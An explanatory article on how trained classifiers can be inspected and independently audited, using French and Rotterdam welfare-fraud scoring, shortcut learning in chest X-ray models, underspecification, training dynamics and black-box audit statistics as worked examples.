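# How Trained Classifiers Can Be Inspected and Independently Verified

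## What a trained classifier is, and why its weights do not explain it

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. Hospitals use classifiers to flag suspicious scans, employers to rank job applications, welfare agencies to choose which benefit files to check, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. In many of these systems, a training procedure derived the sorting rules from past examples, and the rules exist only as numbers inside the model, called weights. Inspecting a classifier means finding out which properties of the input its output depends on. Independent verification means that someone who neither built nor runs the classifier confirms what it does.

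### From examples to weights

Before training starts, people choose the examples, the label for each example, the properties that the model receives as inputs, and the mathematical form of the model. The French family-benefits system is an unusually well documented example. Its local offices (CAF) pay 13.8 million households a month, and a classifier scores every recipient's file for the risk of overpayment. In 2024 those scores led to 166,000 checks, a third of them on-site visits. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the builders of the newest version used 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had already checked. They labelled a file positive if it contained an overpayment of at least 600 euros that ran for at least six months, which was true of 18% of the sample. They removed nationality, sex and address before training,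 and they chose a logistic model because people can read that kind of model.

A version with two inputs shows how such a model works. Let x₁ be 1 if the household includes a child over 19 and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be 1 if a legal guardian manages the file. The classifier forms a sum

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is a further weight that applies to every file. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's scores lie from the labels. For one example with label y (1 for a large overpayment, 0 for none) the usual loss is

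L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is (p − y)x₁. One training step subtracts a small multiple of that slope from w₁ and updates the other weights in the same way, each using its own slope.

Suppose that b = −1.5, w₁ = 0.41 and w₂ = −1.20, and that the next file has an adult child, no guardian and a large overpayment. The model gives a large overpayment a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 1.38. With a step size of 0.1, b and w₁ each rise by 0.075, while w₂ does not change because x₂ is 0. The probability for the same file is now 0.28, and the loss falls to 1.27. Training a large neural network repeats such steps over many examples, with millions or billions of weights instead of three. The loss has no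 term for whether a person could understand the result.

A falling loss may only mean that the model has memorised its examples. Developers therefore run a held-out test, which measures accuracy on examples kept out of training. The result needs a baseline for comparison. In the French sample, 82% of files had no large overpayment, so a classifier that cleared every household would be right 82% of the time without finding any large overpayments.

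The figure also applies only to data from the same source. Rotterdam trained a fraud classifier on welfare recipients whom the city had already investigated. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues at the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes this group as unrepresentative of the city's recipients in general. A held-out portion of such data is skewed in the same way as the rest. A good score also does not reveal the classifier's criteria, meaning the properties of the input that would change the output if they were different. The model may score well by using a shortcut that happens to predict the label in that data, and two models with equal scores may behave differently on other data (underspecification).

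### A model with readable weights

The two weights in the example come from CAF's published table, which lists odds ratios. Raising e to the power of a weight gives the factor by which that input multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), so an adult child multiplies them by about 1.5 (e^0.41) and a guardian by about 0.3 (e^(−1.20)). If b = −1.5, chosen here to match the 18% in the sample, a file with neither property scores 18%. An adult child raises the score to 25%, a guardian lowers it to 6%, and the two together give 9%. A model trained on these two inputs alone would have somewhat different weights, since CAF's figures come from a model with 17 variables. The weights work as criteria because each input adds the same amount to z whatever else the file contains. CAF prints a reason beside most of them: an adult child may have earnings that the household forgot to declare, and a guardian helps with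 the declarations.

Even these weights need careful reading. Among households that receive more than 525 euros a month in family allowances, 29% had a large overpayment, compared with 19% of those that receive none. Yet the odds ratio for the high allowance is 0.8, which lowers the score. These figures are consistent because the weight describes the effect of the allowance with the other variables held constant. Other variables, presumably including the total amount of benefits, account for the extra risk.

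A list of weights also does not show how the classifier scores a population as a whole. The previous French model added coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and turned the sum into a risk score, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. Single-parent families made up 49% of the top 1% of that model's scores but 27% of the long and large overpayments, according to minutes of CAF's ethics committee. Nobody could work out the 49% from the coefficients alone, because it depends on how often the properties occur together in real households. To find it, somebody has to run the model on those households.

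### Why the same reading fails in a deep network

A deep network passes its input through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative results with zero) and hands the result on. Two such units are enough to break the link between weight and criterion. Take

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

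z = h₁ − 2h₂

Switching x₁ on raises z from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0, but lowers z from 1 to 0 when x₂ is 1. Both weights attached to x₁ equal +1, and you cannot tell from either one whether x₁ counts for or against the person. That depends on all the weights together and on the value of x₂. In a real network, an input reaches the output along a vast number of such routes.

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so a classifier may not have one unit for tumours and another for rulers in the photograph. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out using small artificial networks. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that when features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own unit.

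For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The first neuron responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's direction and adds the products. If only one feature is present, its test gives 1 and the other two give −½, so a cut-off at zero correctly identifies the feature. The cut-off still works with two features present, because their tests give ½ each and the absent one gives −1. If all three are present, they cancel and both neurons are at zero, just as when no feature is present. Sharing is useful only when few features occur at once.

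In the toy networks, neurons represented more features as the features became sparser, although some neurons still represented only one and many had one main feature with weaker secondary ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing neurons. This is a problem for an inspector looking for a criterion that matters in only a few cases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes another cause of mixed neurons. Even a network with room for every feature may store features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy results prove that superposition occurs in at least some networks. They don't show how much of the mixing in a given classifier is due to superposition.

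Measurements on trained networks support this. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in small language models, which are in effect classifiers whose categories are the possible next fragments of text. They set a weight to zero, noted where the predictions changed, and had a larger model write a short rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance and the second recovered no more than a quarter. In two ordinary models, 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled weights had a rule that reliably passed on fresh text.

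The test covers only when a weight matters, and tiny effects are hard to measure, which may lower both figures. But hardly any single weight in the ordinary models had a large effect, as we would expect if these models spread each function over many weights. In two models whose training had forced nearly all weights to zero, the shares were 9.6% and 15% of the remaining weights.

### Three sources of opacity

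Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a classifier produces its results. A company or government may keep the workings secret. People may lack the technical expertise to understand them. Even an expert with full access may be unable to follow the model because of its scale and because the way it combines many inputs does not match the way people reason. Arguments about transparency often treat these as one problem, though the remedies differ.

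The national fund behind the French offices (CNAF) released the source code of the model in use on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusing to, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CAF confirms that the code is online for the first time. La Quadrature, a digital-rights group that is challenging the system in court, welcomed the release but said transparency alone was not enough, since an internal study from 2025 had already acknowledged discriminatory effects.

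When readers lack expertise, disclosure helps them only if it comes with an explanation or they can find someone to interpret it. A column of odds ratios means little to most people on benefits. The plain reasons that CAF prints beside the figures help them more than the code does.

Publishing a classifier does little by itself to explain it, because of the model's scale and form, as Rotterdam shows. After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, Braun and colleagues had the source code and the trained model file. They also had the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the code of a web page. The model took in 315 variables and added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, for as many as 4,500 in all. No expert could tell from reading these how the model treated women. The reporters found out through an experiment that disclosure had made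 possible. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores.

Developers can also change the form of the model to make it easier to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights were zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was not. They could then trace the whole mechanism a model used to choose the right closing quotation mark. Each of the three mechanisms they worked through by hand still took about a day, and they expect that such models will never match the most capable ones.

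### What an inspector may ask, and with what access

Four separate questions come up when somebody examines a classifier, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

The model's **behavior** is what it outputs, including how often it errs and which groups it scores highly. The 49% figure for single parents describes this behavior.

**Why does it behave that way?** This question is about which criteria the classifier uses and how it combines them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. The Rotterdam swap partly answers the question. It establishes that sex is a criterion but does not show how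 the trees use it.

Inspectors need to know whether the model they are examining is the one in use. Rotterdam's director of income said the model the city had shared was the one it used in 2020. A recipient whom the city flagged in 2018 would need further evidence that the same model had produced her score.

A finding about a classifier may not hold later, even if its weights stay the same. CAF keeps its weights fixed for years while circumstances change. Its previous model was trained on data ending in March 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026, though two of the benefits it scored were reformed while it was in service. The replacement model blends two fixed sets of weights in proportions that shift every month until March 2027. The odds ratio for an adult child is 1.5 in the outgoing set and 2.1 in the incoming one, so the effect of having an adult child on a household's score will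 change without any retraining.

Which of these questions an inspector can pursue depends on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as scores or the activations of particular units.
- White-box access opens the weights and all internal computations.
- Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the records of development.

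Usage of these terms varies slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access. It also treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, whereas Casper and colleagues hold that rigorous audits need more. Rotterdam's reporters obtained white-box access and much outside-the-box access, but they still could not compare the model's accuracy for men and women because the city withheld the records of who had committed fraud, citing privacy.

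## How training gives a classifier its criteria, and how they shift on the way

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and for most tasks several quite different rules would lower it by about the same amount. The rule a classifier ends up with depends on the data, on which rules gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments described above) reaches first, and on when the developers stop training.

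### A tag that outscores the clinical sign

Suppose developers train a classifier to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, half of which are positive. One of the hospitals that supplied the images treats most of the severe cases, and its machines print a small tag in the corner. The tag appears on 95% of the positive X-rays and 5% of the negative ones. A cloudy patch in the lung, which is a clinical sign of pneumonia, appears on 90% of the positive X-rays and 10% of the negative ones.

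A rule that uses only the tag is right for 95% of these images, and a rule that uses only the patch is right for 90%. The held-out test uses images from the same collection, so the accuracies are the same and the tag rule scores higher. At a hospital that prints the tag on images of sick and healthy patients at the same rate, and has equal numbers of each, the tag rule would be right for 50% of patients, while the patch rule would still be right for 90%. The tag is a shortcut, a criterion that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The patch is a core feature because it is related to the diagnosis for the reason doctors care about.

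A trained classifier would probably use both. Let each input be +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent, and assume that the tag and the patch make their errors independently. The weights with the lowest loss are then ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the tag and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for the patch:

z = 2.94 × tag + 2.20 × patch

The tag has the larger weight, so it decides every case in which the tag and the patch disagree. With a cut-off at 50%, adding the patch therefore changes no yes-or-no decisions, and accuracy stays at 95% on the held-out test and 50% in the second hospital. The scores do change. An X-ray with a tag scores 95% under the tag rule, but with the patch as a second criterion it scores 99% if the patch is present and 68% if it is not. The average loss falls from 0.20 to 0.12, so gradient descent keeps increasing the patch's weight while accuracy stays flat. Someone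 who watches only accuracy would not see that the classifier has gained a second criterion.

### Shortcuts in real chest X-rays

Hospitals unintentionally supply such tags. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but on only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on those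 from Indiana.

In this case the hospital worked as the tag. About nine in ten of the positive images in the pooled collection came from Mount Sinai, but only a fifth of the negative ones did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training sites. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

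The Indiana set had only 39 positive images, so the figure of 0.815 has a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885), and the hospitals may have differed in other ways too. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by building five artificial collections, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. With a roughly tenfold difference, its held-out score rose but its Indiana score did not. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that the models exploited the difference more as it grew. It also warns that training at a single hospital may not avoid the problem, because intensive-care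 patients and outpatients may go through different scanners, in which case the scanner predicts the disease.

The early COVID-19 classifiers were a more extreme case. Their builders had often taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from 408 positive images, mostly figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The researchers then took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small letters that mark left and right. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker style common among the positives and fell when it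 received the style common among the negatives. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on ready-made image features, had the same gap between performance on X-rays from the training sources and on X-rays from elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that part of the performance that remained in the outside test on Spanish images may also have come from a shortcut, because differences in patient positioning predicted the label there too. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the total performance.

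How people assemble a collection of images strongly affects whether a classifier can learn shortcuts from it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The search covered only particular image properties, so those three collections may contain other shortcuts. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason.

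### When the data do not choose between rules

In the hospital-tag example, the shortcut scores better than the clinical sign, so every training run would push the classifier toward it. But if the tag and the patch appear on exactly the same training images, only the sum of their weights affects the scores. Classifiers with weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 would have the same training loss and the same accuracy on the held-out test, yet they would behave quite differently at a hospital where one feature appears without the other. Nothing in the usual procedure determines which of the three a developer gets, a problem called underspecification.

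D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google (2020) showed that underspecification affects the kinds of model that companies deploy. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, is the founding study of underspecification, though earlier work had described the same condition under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". The researchers trained the same model many times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. (For one photo classifier they also varied the distribution from which they drew those weights.) They checked that the resulting models did equally well on the ordinary held-out test, then gave them all a stress test, with inputs designed to differ from the training data in one chosen way.

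| Classifier | Runs | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger photo classifier | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, scoring how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with women's share of each occupation 0.3 to 0.7 |
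| BERT, matching pronouns to nouns | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with women's share of each occupation 0.26 to 0.51 |

The language results are the most relevant to criteria. The stress test, for example, compared a model's similarity score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". Some runs followed employment statistics closely and others much less so, although the data and design were the same. For the photo classifiers, a model's rank on the ordinary test was at best weakly related to its rank on the distorted images. Two ResNets trained by the same procedure gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test photographs and for 51% of a set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

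D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with two medical classifiers, training each one ten times. For the classifier that detected diabetic eye disease, scores varied more between runs on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two runs had matching scores on the four familiar camera types but clearly different scores on the fifth. For the classifier that sorted skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied between runs, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

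Simple models have the same problem. The researchers also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, and each model used a different representative from every such cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied far more on other participants, and a model's scores on the two groups were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.135).

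The spread was widest on photographs so badly distorted that the average model got four out of five wrong. On the familiar objects in unusual settings, it was only about twice the ordinary spread for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT. But changing the seed explores only a small part of the range of models that fit the data, so the true range of behaviour is probably wider. A verifier therefore cannot carry over a clean result from one training run to another, even if the code, data and test score are the same.

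D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this condition from the structural one in the hospital-tag example. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around spots they think are cancerous. The ink carried information that the image of the lesion may have lacked, so the most accurate model for that data had to use it. Training ten models on such data and comparing them would not expose the shortcut, because all ten would share it.

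### Easy criteria come first

Gradient descent favours some rules over others, so chance plays a smaller part than the last few paragraphs may suggest. Networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. This bias helps explain why large networks do well on new data similar to their training data. It also favours shortcuts, such as relying on a printed tag, which is usually easier to detect than a faint change in the lung.

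Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove a version of this for a simplified setting. They assume a network with two layers, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss from random starting weights. Every input is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut feature and random noise, and all the features point in directions at right angles to each other. Both the number of examples and the width of the network must exceed the number of input dimensions by a certain margin. Under these conditions, with high probability, the network's response to the two kinds of feature after t early steps is

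core: k × t × ‖v_c‖² × n_c/n

shortcut: k × t × ‖v_s‖² × (n_same − n_other)/n

plus errors that shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Here k is the same constant in both lines, ‖v‖ is the strength of the feature, n is the number of examples and n_c is the number in the class. The last two counts, n_same and n_other, are the examples with the shortcut inside and outside that class.

For the X-rays, with the patch now present on every positive image, the last factor is 0.5 for the patch and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the tag. If both are equally strong, the network's response to the patch grows slightly faster. If the tag is twice as strong, its squared term is four times as large, and the response to the tag grows 3.6 times as fast as the response to the patch. In this setting, the network can therefore come to respond more to a crisp printed mark than to a perfectly predictive clinical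 sign.

A second theorem applies somewhat later, but still early in training. Under this theorem, the network's output on typical examples depends almost entirely on the shortcut if exceptions to the shortcut are rare and the shortcut varies much less from image to image, relative to its strength, than the core feature does. Neither theorem covers the end of training. Yang and colleagues expect similar results for deeper networks, but their support is earlier work and experiments rather than a full proof.

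In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in deep networks trained on real images by measuring each image's prediction depth. At each layer, they found the training images whose internal values were closest to those of the given image, and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this label no longer changes. The label settles in the first few layers for easy images and near the end for hard ones.

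Murali and colleagues tested when a shortcut harms a model by stacking pairs of pictures. The lower picture showed the object to classify, and the upper one served as the shortcut because it matched the label in every training example. When the lower pictures were coats and dresses and the upper ones were handwritten digits, which are easier, accuracy on held-out pairs was 99.95%, but it fell to 50.75% when the digits were blanked out. When the upper pictures were photographs of aeroplanes and cars, which are harder than the clothes, accuracy was 99.12% with the photographs and 98.95% without them, so the network had barely used them. Murali and colleagues conclude that shortcuts harm a model only if they are easier for it than the core feature. Another pairing gave an intermediate result, with accuracy averaging 69% and a spread of 20 points over four runs. Which features are easy also depends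 on the network's architecture. A white patch whose position gave away the label misled one type of network but had no effect on another type that ignores position.

Murali and colleagues then studied a real shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. The researchers trained a classifier on NIH images and tested how well it distinguished patients with a collapsed lung from the same set of healthy patients. Its AUC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not. After one epoch, a single pass through the training data, many images already had a prediction depth of 4 or 40 in a network of 121 layers. Heat maps showed that these layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks. The number of images at each of these depths hardly changed during the rest of training. In every dataset with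 a shortcut that they tried, the warning sign was visible within two epochs, but the accuracy and AUC curves never revealed it.

Prediction depth measures how easy an image is for the network, and an easy criterion may be sound. Handwritten digits, for example, have an average depth of 2.2 with no shortcut. A cluster of images at shallow depth is suspicious only when the task is hard for experts, such as detecting a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Even then, a person has to look at what the early layers respond to.

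### What later training adds and what it leaves in place

Once the classifier has learned to use the tag, gradient descent can still increase the patch's weight, but about five times more slowly than it would have without the tag. The previous section gave the slope of the loss as (p − y)x, so each example pulls on a weight in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. At the start, every score is 50%, so every X-ray pulls with strength 0.5. After the classifier has learned to use the tag, 95% of the X-rays have scores close to their labels and pull with strength 0.05, while the other 5% pull with strength 0.95. The average pull is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which is 19% of what it was at the start.

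The general factor is 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives it in a study of how a shortcut's difficulty affects the rest of training. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten of these values, the shortcut is the product of four others, and the two agree on 90% of the examples. A product of more values is harder to learn because each additional value weakens the initial slope. The researchers could therefore set the difficulty of each feature exactly, which nobody can do with X-rays.

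Their small networks took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was easier or more reliable. A weak correlation made little difference, but beyond a certain strength the delay rose steeply. Even a shortcut nearly as hard as the core feature slowed learning, so the boundary Murali and colleagues drew between harmful and harmless shortcuts may be less sharp than their results suggest. The networks eventually learned the core feature when they had unlimited fresh data, even if the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time, but with limited data the delay left them less accurate.

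Learning the core feature did not remove the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer and found that it could still decode the shortcut from the layer before. The original weights on the shortcut also stayed high. In their networks, the two features mostly occupied separate groups of neurons, and the neurons that had specialised in the shortcut remained specialised in it.

The loss function is one reason for this. Suppose the patch is always right and the tag is right 95% of the time. If the classifier uses only the tag, the best weight for it is 2.94. When the patch already contributes 5 to z, the best weight for the tag is still about 1.5, and it stays near that value however large the patch's contribution becomes. The tag would no longer change any decision, but it would still raise or lower every score. In the experiments, only weak shortcuts faded. When the shortcut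 and the core feature agreed on about 60% of the examples, the network gradually lost the shortcut as it learned the core feature.

A network sometimes learns a shortcut before the core feature, but it can also learn the two side by side. SPARE, a remedy developed by Yang and colleagues, relies on the shortcut coming first. It groups the examples by the network's output in the first few epochs, treats the small groups as exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them more weight in further training. SPARE worked well on standard benchmarks, but Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut in those benchmarks is far simpler than the core feature, which makes the task easier. They then tried features that build up in steps, where learning one part helps with the next, as they believe happens in realistic data. Here the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. On this data,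 and on a harder set of stacked pictures, SPARE and a similar method found the exceptions poorly. The examples that were both picked and true exceptions made up less than half of the two groups combined, and accuracy on the exceptions did not improve.

The evidence on separate phases is therefore mixed. The theorem and the prediction-depth study concern strong, easy shortcuts, which Zech and DeGrave also found in hospital data. An early check may find nothing if the shortcut is about as subtle as the disease. Most of Qiu and colleagues' results come from artificial strings and two-layer networks, although they saw similar patterns in several image datasets.

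### Stopping at the best score

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and score them on a validation set, which is another part of the data kept out of training and used to make choices along the way. Zech and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for three epochs. DeGrave and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation AUC. In both studies, the validation images came from the same sources as the training images and carried the same shortcuts.

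In the hospital-tag example, a checkpoint that relied on the patch alone would reach 90% accuracy. All the checkpoints that used the tag would reach 95%, whether or not they also used the patch, apart from chance differences in the validation sample. Choosing by loss would favour a later checkpoint, in which the patch affects the scores, but that checkpoint would give the tag as much weight as before. Training longer or stopping earlier does not solve the problem as long as the validation data contain the tag.

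### What follows for an auditor

A finding about a classifier's criteria belongs to one checkpoint. An auditor who examined the lung classifier after its first epoch would have found the drains but little of what the deeper layers learned later. In an experiment with a weak shortcut, an early audit would have reported a criterion that the finished model had largely lost. Developers who keep training after an audit may have changed the criteria even if the accuracy is the same to a decimal place. (Retraining after release raises the same issue, and a later section deals with it.)

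The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes research on language models which found that the overall mechanism for a task stayed the same between checkpoints while the individual neurons involved changed considerably. An auditor's report that a certain neuron detects a certain property may therefore be wrong a few thousand training steps later, though a description of the mechanism could still be right.

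The finished weights also don't show how the criteria arose. The two-input X-ray model has exactly one set of weights with the lowest loss, and training reaches it from any starting point. An inspector who reads 2.94 and 2.20 cannot tell whether the model learned to use the tag first or last, or that it did so because data from two hospitals was pooled. Zech and colleagues explained their model's high score by comparing the disease rates in the training data, which they could not have learned from the weights.

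Traces of early training can mislead people who inspect a finished classifier. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single category, and researchers once hoped to understand a network by interpreting them. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies found that these neurons hurt performance, and then that they were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who inspected only the finished network could reasonably have mistaken them for its main criteria.

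### The case for studying training itself

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form and change during training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology, whereas most work on networks' internals resembles the anatomy of a grown organism. Researchers apply their usual tools to a series of checkpoints saved during training instead of one finished model. In language models, they found that a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns appears abruptly early in training, when the model's ability to learn from its prompt also jumps.

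Biderman and colleagues make the broadest argument for this approach. They object to the habit of patching faults in finished models. For example, after users noticed that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's requests, which left the underlying bias in place. They argue that a science of training would let developers predict a model's properties before the run ends, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want.

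Developers can forecast a model's loss well from smaller models. Predicting memorisation has had some success, since a large model's partly trained checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. Predicting bias has had much less success. Biderman and colleagues consider an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they really work in it. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and no known training method achieves the goal. They also cite a finding, consistent with the experiments on shortcuts, that classifiers exaggerate a bias in their data mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the category the classifier is meant to find.

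Critics doubt that such a science is needed, because engineering has produced better models every year without it. They also doubt that it is possible, because training may be too complex and random for useful theory. People who work on safety add that deployed systems need fixes now. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but reply that many of them fail under small changes, such as putting a forbidden question in the past tense. On randomness, they point to genetics and thermodynamics, which make good predictions about random processes. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the properties auditors care about will be predictable, and Biderman and colleagues describe progress on fairness as barely begun.

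One drawback of this approach is the storage it needs. The BERT model in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments has 340 million weights, so a checkpoint takes about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and 100 checkpoints from each of their five initial training runs would take about 680 gigabytes. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

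Developers would have to keep logs too, including the random seed, the order in which the model saw the data, and the measure they used to choose the final checkpoint. The order matters because examples seen late in training have more influence. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two questions: which examples shaped a particular model, and which would matter if someone shuffled the data and trained again. Without a log of the order, an outside inspector can answer only the second.

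Repeated runs take the most computation, but they are the only way to tell a stable criterion from one that depends on the random seed. They are practical for a hospital classifier. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours per run on a single graphics card, so ten runs take a little over two days. Requiring ten runs of the largest language models would be unreasonable, and Kendiukhov lists scale among the main unsolved problems of the field. It is therefore more realistic to require such records for small classifiers, which most hospitals and welfare agencies use. The requirement has to be in force before training starts, because an auditor who arrives afterwards can study only the checkpoints and logs that the developer kept.

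## Testing a classifier from the outside

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and record the answers. Researchers tested employers in much the same way long before they tested software. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* recounts an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. A classifier is easier to test than an employer because it can process thousands of résumés at little cost.

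Cen and Alur favour queries as the basis of an audit because queries give evidence about the trained model itself. An inspector who has only the training data and procedure cannot tell what the finished classifier does, because the same data and procedure can produce classifiers that behave differently (underspecification). Queries also work the same way on 500 decision trees as on a neural network. They don't show what the developers intended, whether the developers worked carefully, or how to repair a fault.

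### An audit as a statistical test

An auditor sees a classifier's outputs on a few thousand inputs but wants to draw a conclusion about inputs that nobody has sent. Cen and Alur therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor sets a limit on a quantity, for example that the shares of men and women whom the classifier flags may differ by at most two percentage points. The auditor also chooses the population from which the inputs come, the number of queries, and how often they will accept failing a classifier that respects the limit or passing one that exceeds it.

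A test result holds only for the population chosen for the test. For example, testing a pneumonia classifier on more X-rays from the original collection would not reveal that it relies on a hospital's printed tag.

An audit also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. If the auditor presumes that the classifier complies, the operator passes unless the data show a violation, and so has no incentive to volunteer evidence. If the auditor presumes a violation, the operator has to supply enough evidence to overturn it. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law.

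### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^3000

At p = 0.1% the chance is just under 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. (The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of queries.) That may still be a lot of failures. In the French benefits system, 0.1% of the 13.8 million households is 13,800.

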